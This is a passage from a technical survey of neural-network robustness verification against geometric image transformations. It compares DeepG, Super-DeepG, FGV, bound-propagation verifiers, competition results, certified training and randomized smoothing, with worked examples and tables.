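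Comparisons with DeepG's published results combine the effects of the extra lines and the exact verifier, VENUS. Of 98 correctly classified MNIST digits, DeepG certified 86 for rotations of up to 30 degrees, while VENUS certified 89 with single lines and 91 with two. For CIFAR-10 with a combined rotation and shear, DeepG certified 54.2%, VENUS with single lines 65.0%, and VENUS with two lines 66.0%. Nearly all of the CIFAR-10 gain therefore came from the verifier, which also used a constraint keeping pixel values in their valid range.

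The bounds are slow to compute. Durand and colleagues, who later extended the method to changes of perspective, rewrote it to start from better intervals and process pixels in parallel. For rotations of 5 degrees, this cut the time to bound a CIFAR-10 image on a laptop from 910 to 99 seconds. For 20 degrees, it cut the time only from 891 to 531 seconds, because the program had to subdivide many more intervals. Using two lines each for the upper and lower bounds reduced the area between them by up to 7%.

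### Closed formulas on a graphics processor

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, returns to one line per side and is designed for speed. DeepG runs a solver for each pixel and then an iterative search whose length varies from pixel to pixel. Neither suits a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast when it runs the same calculation thousands of times at once. Super-DeepG replaces both with formulas of fixed length.

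The formula for the line rests on a simple observation. If an upper line touched none of the samples, the program could lower it until it did, and the average gap would shrink. So the best line passes through at least one sample, and the program can try each in turn. Once the line has to pass through a given sample, only its slope is free, and the other samples limit the slope to a range. The average gap depends on the height of the line at the mean of the sampled parameters, so the best slope is always at one end of that range. In the example the mean is v = 1:

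| Line passes through the sample at | Permitted slopes | Best slope | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 or more | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | −0.4 or less | −0.4 | 0.375 |

The two middle rows give the same line, 0.45 + 0.1v, which is also the linear program's solution. The published formula, which is for lower lines, has its two cases swapped. For the leftmost sample, it requires a comparison with samples further left, but there are none. Code with this error would produce looser but still valid bounds, because the correction makes any line a valid bound.

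To compute the correction, Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal intervals and evaluates all the centres at once. To match DeepG's tolerance ε over a range of width w, N must be at least L·w/(2ε), where L is the Lipschitz constant. The steepest pixel in the MNIST rotation test had a constant of 29 per radian. For that pixel, a tolerance of 0.001 over a one-degree range (about 0.0175 radians) requires about 250 intervals. A uniform grid also evaluates points where the residual is far below its maximum, but this takes little extra time on a GPU.

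Cohen and colleagues ran both programs on the networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained, using the first 100 test images:

| Test | Clean accuracy | DeepG: certified, time per image | Super-DeepG: certified, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98%, 210.72 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65%, 2,389.70 s | 65%, 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 79% | 69%, 248.13 s | 75%, 0.83 s |
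| CIFAR-10, shearing | 72% | 69%, 278.29 s | 69%, 0.71 s |
| MNIST, shift in two directions | 99% | 98%, 460.93 s | 98%, 1.34 s |

Clean accuracy varies between the rows because each transformation has its own network. With ten sampled angles instead of a thousand, the CIFAR-10 rotation test took 1.90 seconds per image and still certified 65%.

On MNIST, Super-DeepG was 526 times faster than DeepG, but its new formulas don't account for all of the speed-up. DeepG has no GPU version, so it ran on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor, inside a software container that slowed it further. Super-DeepG ran on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. The times also include the verifier, which differs between the two programs. The comparison doesn't separate these effects. For someone who has a GPU and wants a certificate, the total time is still the relevant measure, and it falls from 40 minutes to a few seconds per CIFAR-10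 image.

Both programs can produce unsound bounds if their Lipschitz constants are too small. Suppose a bug gave the example residual a constant of 0.3 instead of 0.5. With four intervals the correction would be 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20, and the resulting line, 0.65 + 0.1v, would pass below the true peak. Such mistakes are easy to make, because the steepest slope can occur at a parameter value that the program doesn't check. When Durand and colleagues rewrote the piecewise-linear method, they added candidate values that the original search had omitted. Super-DeepG takes its Lipschitz code from that method's original implementation, so any error in that code would carry over.

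### Splitting the range or refining the correction

All these programs can also use *input splitting*, as in the earlier MNIST test with its 6-degree and 1-degree pieces. Each piece has its own bounds and its own verifier run, so sixty 1-degree pieces need sixty runs. By contrast, cutting the range into intervals for the correction only determines how far a line has to move, and the whole range still has one line.

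In that test, Cohen and colleagues varied both the pieces and the intervals, and they set the results beside the published figure for the piecewise-linear method:

| Method | Size of pieces | Samples | Intervals for the correction | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98% | 8.54 s |
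| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98% | 0.40 s |

At equal piece size, the piecewise-linear bounds with their exact verifier certify five more images in a hundred. Smaller pieces more than make up the difference and also make the fine correction unnecessary. With 1-degree pieces, cutting the samples from 1,000 to 10 and the intervals from 14,500 to 250 lost no certified images. In further tests, raising the intervals from 250 to 25,000 barely helped at any piece size.

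The table's comparison of the two methods is only approximate. Cohen and colleagues could not run the piecewise-linear program, so its time comes from the original publication and was measured on an Intel processor without a GPU. That publication also describes the test as ten pieces of 3 degrees, which would cover only half of the range from −30 to 30. Either the pieces were 6 degrees wide, as the table lists, or the tests covered different ranges.

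The example pixel shows why smaller pieces are so effective. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the best single lines enclose an area of 1.0, which even a perfect correction can't reduce. If the program cuts the range at v = 1, the curve is straight in each half, so the upper and lower bounds coincide and the area is zero. That cut happens to fall on the peak, but with three equal pieces, where the peak lies in the middle of the second, the total area is still only 0.11. On a smooth stretch of curve, the gap between the best lines is at most c·w²/8, where w is the width of the piece and c bounds the curve's second derivative, so halving the width cuts this maximum to a quarter. Smaller input sets also let the verifier approximate the network itself more closely.

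Tight bounds can't replace splitting for another reason. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a standard linear verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of a vertical bar and the same bar rotated by 90 degrees is a grey cross. If the network classifies the cross as a different symbol, no single pass can certify the whole rotation, even with perfect bounds on every pixel. The only remedy is to split the range of angles until the averages within each piece look like the original.

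Splitting takes more computation because every piece needs another run of the verifier. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* therefore argues for adding lines instead, which requires only a few more small linear programs and no extra verifier runs. This argument is strong for an exact verifier that may take half an hour per run, but weak for Super-DeepG, which needs about 7 milliseconds per piece on MNIST, including verification. Once a fast verifier is precise enough for the network, using many small pieces is the better choice.

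Larger pictures need far more pieces. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG used pieces of 0.02 degrees, or 500 for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way. It certified 18% of the images for a network that had a clean accuracy of 59% and was not trained against geometric changes. Cohen and colleagues also compare Super-DeepG with FGV, a faster interval-based method that does best on networks trained for it.

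### The cost of more parameters

Splitting is cheap only while the transformation has few parameters. If each of d parameters has k pieces, the verifier has to run k^d times. Sixty pieces per parameter take Super-DeepG 0.40 seconds for an MNIST image with one parameter. If the time per piece stayed the same, the totals would grow as follows:

| Parameters | Pieces | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
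| 1 | 60 | 0.40 s |
| 2 | 3,600 | 24 s |
| 3 | 216,000 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 12,960,000 | 24 hours |

The time per piece also grows with the number of parameters, d. The correction uses a grid with N cells along each parameter, so 250 intervals become 62,500 cells with two parameters and about 15.6 million with three. The allowance added at each centre becomes a sum with one term per parameter, which loosens the bound unless N increases. Instead of a line, the program needs a flat surface that touches d + 1 samples, and it tries every group of that size. This enumeration is practical because ten samples are usually enough. For a two-parameter transformation, ten samples form only 120 groups of three, compared with 166 million for a thousand samples.

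The shift test is the only two-parameter case in the comparison with DeepG. It covers shifts of up to one pixel in each direction with 100 square pieces and takes 1.34 seconds per image, or about 13 milliseconds per piece. DeepG's search is slower but wastes less computation here, because it subdivides only the cells where the violation could be largest and cuts them along the parameter that matters most.

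With four or five parameters, the ranges have to be small. Balunović and colleagues certified 72% of correctly classified MNIST digits against a combination of shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness changes, with rotations of up to 2 degrees and similarly small limits on the rest. Without shearing, but with rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%, DeepG certified only 34%. In both tests, 100 random combinations per image produced no errors. Many of the uncertified digits were therefore probably robust, although 100 points cover a four-dimensional range only sparsely.

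## Carrying the bounds through the network, and training for it

After finding a relaxation that contains every transformed picture, the verifier still has to prove that the network gives the correct class the highest score everywhere in that relaxation. It does this by bounding the values in one layer after another. Loose bounds take milliseconds to compute, while exact methods can take many minutes per image. Training affects this tradeoff, because a network can learn weights for which even the fast methods give narrow bounds.

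### A two-neuron example

Suppose a white bar moves to the right by v pixels, with v between 0 and 1. The pixel just to the right of the bar brightens from 0 to 1, so its brightness p equals v. A small network feeds p into two ReLU neurons,

h₁ = max(0, p − 0.25) and h₂ = max(0, p − 0.5),

and the score of the correct class exceeds that of the only other class by the margin

m = h₁ − h₂ + b,

where b is a constant. Since h₁ is never smaller than h₂, and both are zero at p = 0, the smallest margin over the whole range is exactly b. With b = 0.3 the network is robust, and a verifier should be able to prove it.

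*Interval propagation* keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the program computes the new midpoints by passing the old ones through the layer. It computes the new half-widths by multiplying the old ones by the absolute values of the weights and adding the results. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the interval. Here p lies in [0, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.75] and h₂ in [0, 0.5]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so certification fails. That margin combines the value of h₁ at the start of the shift with the value of h₂ at the end, and no single picture produces both.

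DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, instead keep a lower and an upper line for each neuron. If the input z of a ReLU is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is a straight line over that range. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), with formula u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A common rule is to use slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

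The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Because h₁ enters with a plus sign, the verifier replaces it with its lower line, p − 0.25. It replaces h₂, which enters with a minus sign, with its upper line, 0.5p. The result is

m ≥ (p − 0.25) − 0.5p + 0.3 = 0.5p + 0.05,

which is at least 0.05, so certification succeeds. Both lines still depend on p, so the rise in h₂ cancels against the rise in h₁. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only pixels remain, and then inserts each pixel's linear bounds in the transformation parameter. Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG as an extra first layer of the network, so standard CROWN software carries out this last step too.

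### Splitting neurons into cases

A smaller b makes the same example harder:

| Method | Guaranteed margin | b = 0.3 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | b − 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds, slope from the rule | b − 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | b − 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.075 | −0.025 |
| One neuron split into two cases | b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

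The third row shows α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower slopes step by step to improve the final bound. The best slope for h₁ here is 0.5. At b = 0.1, no slope gives a bound tight enough to certify the network, although it is still robust.

*Branch-and-bound* closes this gap by treating a neuron's two states separately. If h₂ is off, the margin is h₁ + b, which is at least b. If h₂ is on, then h₁ is on as well, and the margin is exactly 0.25 + b. If a case remains unproved, the program splits it on another neuron. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and the program can determine exactly whether the property holds. The method is therefore complete, but n uncertain neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons.

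A *mixed-integer solver* puts all the cases into one optimisation problem. Each uncertain ReLU, with input z and output h, gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces h = z. VENUS, the slow exact verifier in the piecewise-linear experiments, uses this kind of encoding. Both VENUS and branch-and-bound are complete only for the relaxation they are given.

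### The size of network a verifier can handle

An annual competition runs verification tools on a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the share of problems that each tool solved, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

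| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Small image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56% | 43% | 5% | – |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | – |
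| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% | – | – |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | – | 77.8% | – | 83.3% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16 but fewer than two thirds for transformers about two thousand times smaller. There were only 18 VGG16 problems, and some involved changing only a single pixel. Transformers also contain operations such as softmax that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The organisers left images that basic CROWN verifies easily out of the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems, so the tools would do better on an ordinary sample.

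Most of the image problems concern small pixel changes. MetaRoom, the benchmark closest to a geometric transformation, moves a camera in an indoor scene and uses networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom problems, but the rotations are tiny, for example 0.00025 degrees.

A tool's claim to have proved a property can also be wrong. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, far more than any other tool. The organisers then recounted, accepting counterexamples that missed the exact criterion by a tiny tolerance, and penalised 19 of these proofs as incorrect. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees. Another benchmark had 50 problems, all with counterexamples that are hard to find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50.

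Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branch-and-bound, run on a GPU. The next year's ranking, reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, fits this conclusion. α,β-CROWN again came first, among 13 tools, and second-placed Vibecheck also combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a GPU. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The largest network in the competition was still VGG16. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any neurons, finished ninth, ahead of the complete verifier nnenum.

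### A verifier fast enough for training

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach with their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). It uses plain intervals for both the pixels and the network, and makes up for the loose bounds they give by splitting the parameter range into very many pieces. In the two-neuron example, intervals give the exact bound b once the range of shifts is split into four equal pieces.

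FGV is fast because the weights used to interpolate a transformed pixel from the original pixels depend on the transformation but not on the picture, so it computes an interval for each weight once and reuses it for thousands of images. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the others. When a 3-by-3 picture is scaled by up to 2% either way, a corner pixel's new brightness is between 0.96 and 1 times its old brightness, plus up to 0.02 times the brightness of each adjacent pixel. In Yang and colleagues' example, a corner of brightness 0.55 gets the interval from 0.53 to 0.57, which is about twice as wide as the true range of 0.53 to 0.55.

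For a batch of 128 TinyImageNet images, FGV computed the rotation intervals in 0.003 seconds, whereas Semantify-NN's algorithm took 63 seconds. Part of the difference comes from the GPU, but FGV was still about 220 times faster on a CPU, processing one image at a time.

Training requires this speed because it uses every picture many times. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training pictures, so at 63 seconds per batch, computing the intervals alone would take nearly 14 hours per pass. The training schedule uses intervals in 130 passes, which would take more than ten weeks. With FGV, a complete pass took 49 seconds.

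The method, Certified Geometric Training, adds the verifier's result to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. For a picture x with correct class c, the loss is

κ · ℓ(f(g(x, θ)), c) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(g(x, [θ − ν, θ + ν])), c).

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct class has by far the highest score. The first term applies it to a single picture transformed with a random parameter θ. The second applies it to f̂, the worst-case scores under FGV's bounds for a small part of the parameter range around θ. These are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others. The second term is small only if the intervals are narrow enough to prove the label, so reducing it moves the weights towards a network that FGV can certify.

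Ideally the loss would include every piece of the range. But for 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, the training pieces are 0.001 degrees wide, so each picture would need 20,000 interval runs per pass. Training instead draws one random piece each time, which covers the whole range on average. It starts with κ = 1 and ν = 0, which is the same as ordinary training on transformed pictures, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the pieces.

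### Results of certified training

Yang and colleagues compared their method, FGV, with DeepG on networks trained more conventionally, with random transformations and attacks on individual pixels. They tested FGV on all 10,000 images of each test set, but DeepG was so slow that its figures cover only 100 images.

| Dataset and range, either way | Certified training: clean | Certified by FGV | Conventional training: clean | Certified by DeepG |
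|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 86% |
| MNIST, shift of 2 pixels in both directions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 77% |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 71.3% | 42.3% | 73.2% | 43% |
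| TinyImageNet, shearing 2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | – | – |

The largest gain is in the four-parameter MNIST test, where the certified share rises from 34% to 92.6%. DeepG's linear bounds are tighter than FGV's intervals, so the gain must come from the training and from FGV's many small pieces. On CIFAR-10, the certified shares for 10-degree rotation are about equal. On the 100 images that DeepG used, both methods certified 65%, and FGV's network had higher clean accuracy. The TinyImageNet rows are for a seven-layer network. A larger one, WideResNet, had clean accuracy of 32% to 36% and certified accuracy of 17% to 26%.

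The same researchers also trained a network to predict a steering angle from road photographs of 66 by 200 pixels. They certified an output interval for rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, and adapted the loss to penalise the distance between each end of this interval and the recorded steering angle.

| Training | Average error | Average certified error | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
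| Random rotations | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is a standard remedy for overfitting. For both conventionally trained networks, the certificate is useless because it allows almost any steering angle from −90 to +90 degrees. Certified training narrows the interval to about 5 degrees and gives a smaller ordinary error than training with random rotations alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller error to the interval term, which they say also reduces overfitting. But a narrow interval can still exclude the correct steering angle, and no rotation certificate addresses the average error of more than 5 degrees on untransformed photographs.

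### FGV and Super-DeepG on the same networks

Cohen and colleagues ran FGV and Super-DeepG on networks that had undergone certified training. On CIFAR-10 with 10-degree rotations, FGV certified 63.2% of images in 1.04 seconds per image, using 100,000 pieces, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds, using 1,600. On MNIST both certified 94%, but FGV took 0.002 seconds and Super-DeepG took 0.17. On TinyImageNet the two were again within a percentage point, and Super-DeepG took 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as FGV.

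The certified shares agree so closely because Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's piece sizes to match FGV's results. The test therefore compares how much computation each method needs to reach the same result. It doesn't show how many more images Super-DeepG could certify with smaller pieces.

On networks without geometric certified training, they made FGV's pieces smaller until the certified share stopped rising or the program ran out of memory. Each row below covers 100 images.

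| Network and range, either way | Clean | Best FGV result, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 70%, 2.81 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74% | 23%, 44.40 s | 65%, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79% | 24%, 2.02 s | 75%, 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 72% | 23%, 7.54 s | 69%, 0.18 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 59% | 10%, about 10 s | 18%, 3.73 s |
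| TinyImageNet, scaling 2% | 59% | 35%, 12.96 s | 36%, 4.34 s |
| TinyImageNet, shearing 2% | 59% | 47%, 8.96 s | 48%, 3.16 s |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, FGV certified 23% with a million pieces. Using ten million took 443 seconds per image and certified no more. In exact arithmetic, this stall couldn't last, because the intervals shrink to the true values as the pieces shrink to points. Rounding may explain the stall, since the smallest pieces move a pixel at the edge of the picture by about half a millionth of its width, which is close to the resolution of single-precision numbers.

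FGV did much better on TinyImageNet, nearly matching Super-DeepG for scaling and shearing, even though this network had no geometric training either. The network comes from the verification competition, and its creators used CROWN to train their CIFAR-100 networks for the same event. If they trained this one the same way, its bounds would already be unusually narrow. Certified training for small pixel changes may therefore be enough for FGV to work well on a network.

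### The price in clean accuracy

Interval training penalises useful weights along with harmful ones, because it computes a neuron's half-width by multiplying each input's half-width by the absolute value of its weight and summing the results. A neuron that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour barely reacts when both brighten together, but its interval widens as if one brightened while the other darkened.

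The loss in clean accuracy from certified training depends on the task. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Yang and colleagues got 83.7% clean accuracy from training on random rotations alone and 80.5% from certified training. The loss also depends on the width of the training pieces. With a combined rotation and shear, widening them raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to a peak of 51.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.5% to 69.8%. Still wider pieces lowered both.

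The case for certified training is weaker on TinyImageNet. The competition network has a clean accuracy of 59%, more than twice that of the seven-layer network with certified training. Super-DeepG also certifies a larger share of images for the competition network: 48% against 18.7% for shearing, 36% against 15.2% for scaling, and 18% against 13.1% for rotation. The architectures differ, and with 100 images the margin of error is nearly ten points, enough to explain the difference for rotation but not for shearing or scaling. For those two, a more accurate network with a tighter verifier gave more guarantees than a network trained for the fast verifier.

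### Robust, or only easy to verify

Yang and colleagues also used FGV to judge networks from four kinds of training:

| Training | MNIST, 2-pixel shifts: clean, certified | CIFAR-10, 10° rotation: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 99.4%, 0% | 83.7%, 0.04% |
| The same, with attacks on pixels | 99.4%, 0% | 76.7%, 38.8% |
| The same, with intervals around each pixel | 98.5%, 82.6% | 62.2%, 46.4% |
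| Certified Geometric Training | 99.2%, 89.8% | 80.5%, 63.2% |

The zeros are weak evidence about the networks' robustness. DeepG certified 77% of images against the same MNIST shifts on a network trained with random transformations and pixel attacks, so FGV's 0% for that kind of training is mostly a failure of the verifier. Super-DeepG proved that the CIFAR-10 network on which FGV certified only 23% of images is robust on at least 65% of them. A ranking of training methods by FGV's certified share therefore depends on how easily FGV can verify the networks as well as on how robust they are.

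If FGV's bounds are sound, an image that it certifies is still robust, whether or not the training made the proof easy. Easy verification is also useful to anyone who has to certify many images or repeat the work after each network update. But a certified share from one verifier can't show that one network is more robust than another. That requires running the same tight verifier on both, with pieces small enough that the share stops rising, and attacking the images that remain uncertified. For the CIFAR-10 network with certified training, the published figures show only that the true worst-case accuracy for 10-degree rotations is between 63.2% and 80.5%.

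## Voting over random transformations

Verifiers that track every layer of a network become slow or imprecise as networks grow. Randomized smoothing instead derives its guarantee from a vote over the network's answers on many randomly changed copies of the input. It needs no access to the layers, so the network can have any size or design, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single input.

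Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard theorem in 2019 for random noise added to the pixels. Their guarantee covers pixel changes within a small l2 ball, but even a slight rotation usually moves an image outside it. Fischer et al. and Li et al. added the noise to the transformation parameter instead, so their programs change the image's brightness or position by a random amount.

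### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Let f be the base model and ψ_β the transformation with parameter β. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f(ψ_β(x)) is most likely to give when β comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose this class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B. If the transformations compose exactly, so that ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x), then g gives ψ_γ(x) the same label for every γ smaller in size than

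r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Programs usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which always keeps the guarantee valid and gives r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof treats a transformation of the input as a shift in the noise. When g receives ψ_γ(x), it votes over ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)), which equals ψ_{β+γ}(x). This is the same vote as on x, except that the noise is centred on γ instead of 0. The base model predicts the winning class at some set of parameter values, which has total probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on 0. The last step is to find the lowest probability this set can have when the noise is centred on γ.

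Suppose γ is positive. Moving the centre to the right makes low values less likely and high values more likely, and the ratio of new to old density rises steadily from left to right. The winning class therefore loses most if all its values lie to the left of a single cut-off, a fact that the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistical testing makes precise. The cut-off is at σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and after the move the values to its left have probability

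Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − γ/σ).

With σ = 0.2 and p_A = 0.9, a change of 0.2 can lower the winning share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.256 can lower it to 50%. The same argument limits a rival class's share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + γ/σ), and the radius r is the value of γ at which the two bounds are equal. A base model could have exactly this cut-off, so a larger radius can't be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

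### What the number of samples allows

A program cannot compute p_A exactly, so it counts votes and calculates a lower bound that has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. For example, a program might certify brightness changes using noise of 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, with an error probability of 0.001 and 1,000 samples that all get the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, a unanimous vote would have probability p^1000. This equals 0.001 when p is 0.9931, so the lower bound is 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the radius is 0.2 × 2.46, or about 0.49. A unanimous vote gives the largest possible radius, so 1,000 samples cannot certify a larger change with this noise and error probability.

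| Samples, all unanimous | Lower bound on p_A | Radius with noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.76 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5. Disagreement among the samples has a much larger effect. If 900 of 1,000 samples agree, the radius drops to about 0.22.

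The radius grows in proportion to the width of the noise, as long as the base model can still label the copies. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels, with 100,000 samples per image. With noise of 20 pixels the certified accuracy was 0%, as it would have been for any network, because even a unanimous vote would have given a radius of only 76 pixels. With noise of 30 pixels they certified 50.0% of the images, and with 40 pixels 55.4%. Clean accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% throughout.

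### Transformations that compose exactly

Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice, with any two parameters, equals applying it once with a third parameter that depends smoothly and reversibly on the second. In the simplest cases, the third parameter is the sum of the first two. For example, two brightness changes of 0.1 make one of 0.2, and Gaussian blurs add up too.

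Combined brightness and contrast changes are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write such a change as e^k · (x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. A change with k₁ and b₁ followed by one with k₂ and b₂ equals a single change with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂, so the first contrast change rescales the brightness noise added after it. If an attacker has already raised the contrast by 40%, brightness noise of 0.4 acts on the original picture like noise of about 0.29.

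For such cases, the TSS framework uses a more general theorem that allows any noise distribution. The attacker's transformation turns the original noise distribution into a new one. Let ξ(p) be the smallest probability under the new distribution of any set of parameters that has probability p under the original. The transformation cannot change the label if ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1. With normal noise and additive parameters, this condition gives the radius r above.

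The freedom to choose the noise is useful for blur, whose parameter can't be negative, because exponential noise is never negative either. With a standard deviation of 1 and p_A = 0.99, exponential noise gives a radius of 3.91, whereas normal noise gives 2.33. This comparison assumes that the base model does equally well under both. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise gave the largest average radius for blur on all three of their datasets.

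In practice, transformations can easily fail to compose exactly. If software clips brightened pixels at white, two successive brightness changes are no longer equivalent to a single change. Li and colleagues use mirrored padding for shifts, which loses pixels at the edge, so the exact composition that their shift certificates assume holds only approximately.

### Rotation and the heuristic vote

The first step of the proof fails for interpolated rotation, because two successive rotations don't equal one rotation by the combined angle. The vote on the attacked image is therefore no longer the original vote with the distribution of random angles shifted. Scaling has the same problem.

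Fischer and colleagues offer three methods, which differ in how they deal with this gap. BaseSPT makes no correction for it and votes over random rotations or shifts as if they composed, so there is good reason to expect robustness but no guarantee. They tested it on ordinary networks with no extra training, using 1,000 samples per vote. To attack each picture, they drew 100 random transformations and kept the one that most misled the network on its own, without voting.

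| Dataset and range, either way | Single network, untouched | Single network, attacked | Vote, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30° | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet, rotation 30° | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST, shift of 4 pixels | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, shift of 4 pixels | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| ImageNet, shift of 20 pixels | 76% | 65% | 75% |

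Voting took between 0.9 and 6.7 seconds per image. The results somewhat overstate its robustness, because the attack searched for images that fool the single network, not the vote.

### A guarantee over the data distribution

DistSPT, the second method, makes the interpolation error harmless by nesting one vote inside another:

1. For a picture x, define the interpolation error as the l2 distance between the picture turned twice and the picture turned once by the combined angle.
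2. Choose a limit E that this error almost never exceeds.
3. Replace the base network with an inner vote over random pixel noise. By the 2019 theorem, this vote has a certified l2 radius, and the method counts it as wrong whenever the radius is below E.
4. The inner vote now gives the twice-turned and once-turned pictures the same label. An outer vote over random angles therefore behaves as if rotations composed, and the theorem applies to it.

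For CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues set E to 0.77, about one and a half times the largest error in 1,000 training images. They allowed a probability of 0.001 that the error exceeds E and 0.002 that the inner certificate is wrong. To account for both, they subtracted the sum, 0.003, from p_A and added it to p_B before calculating the radius.

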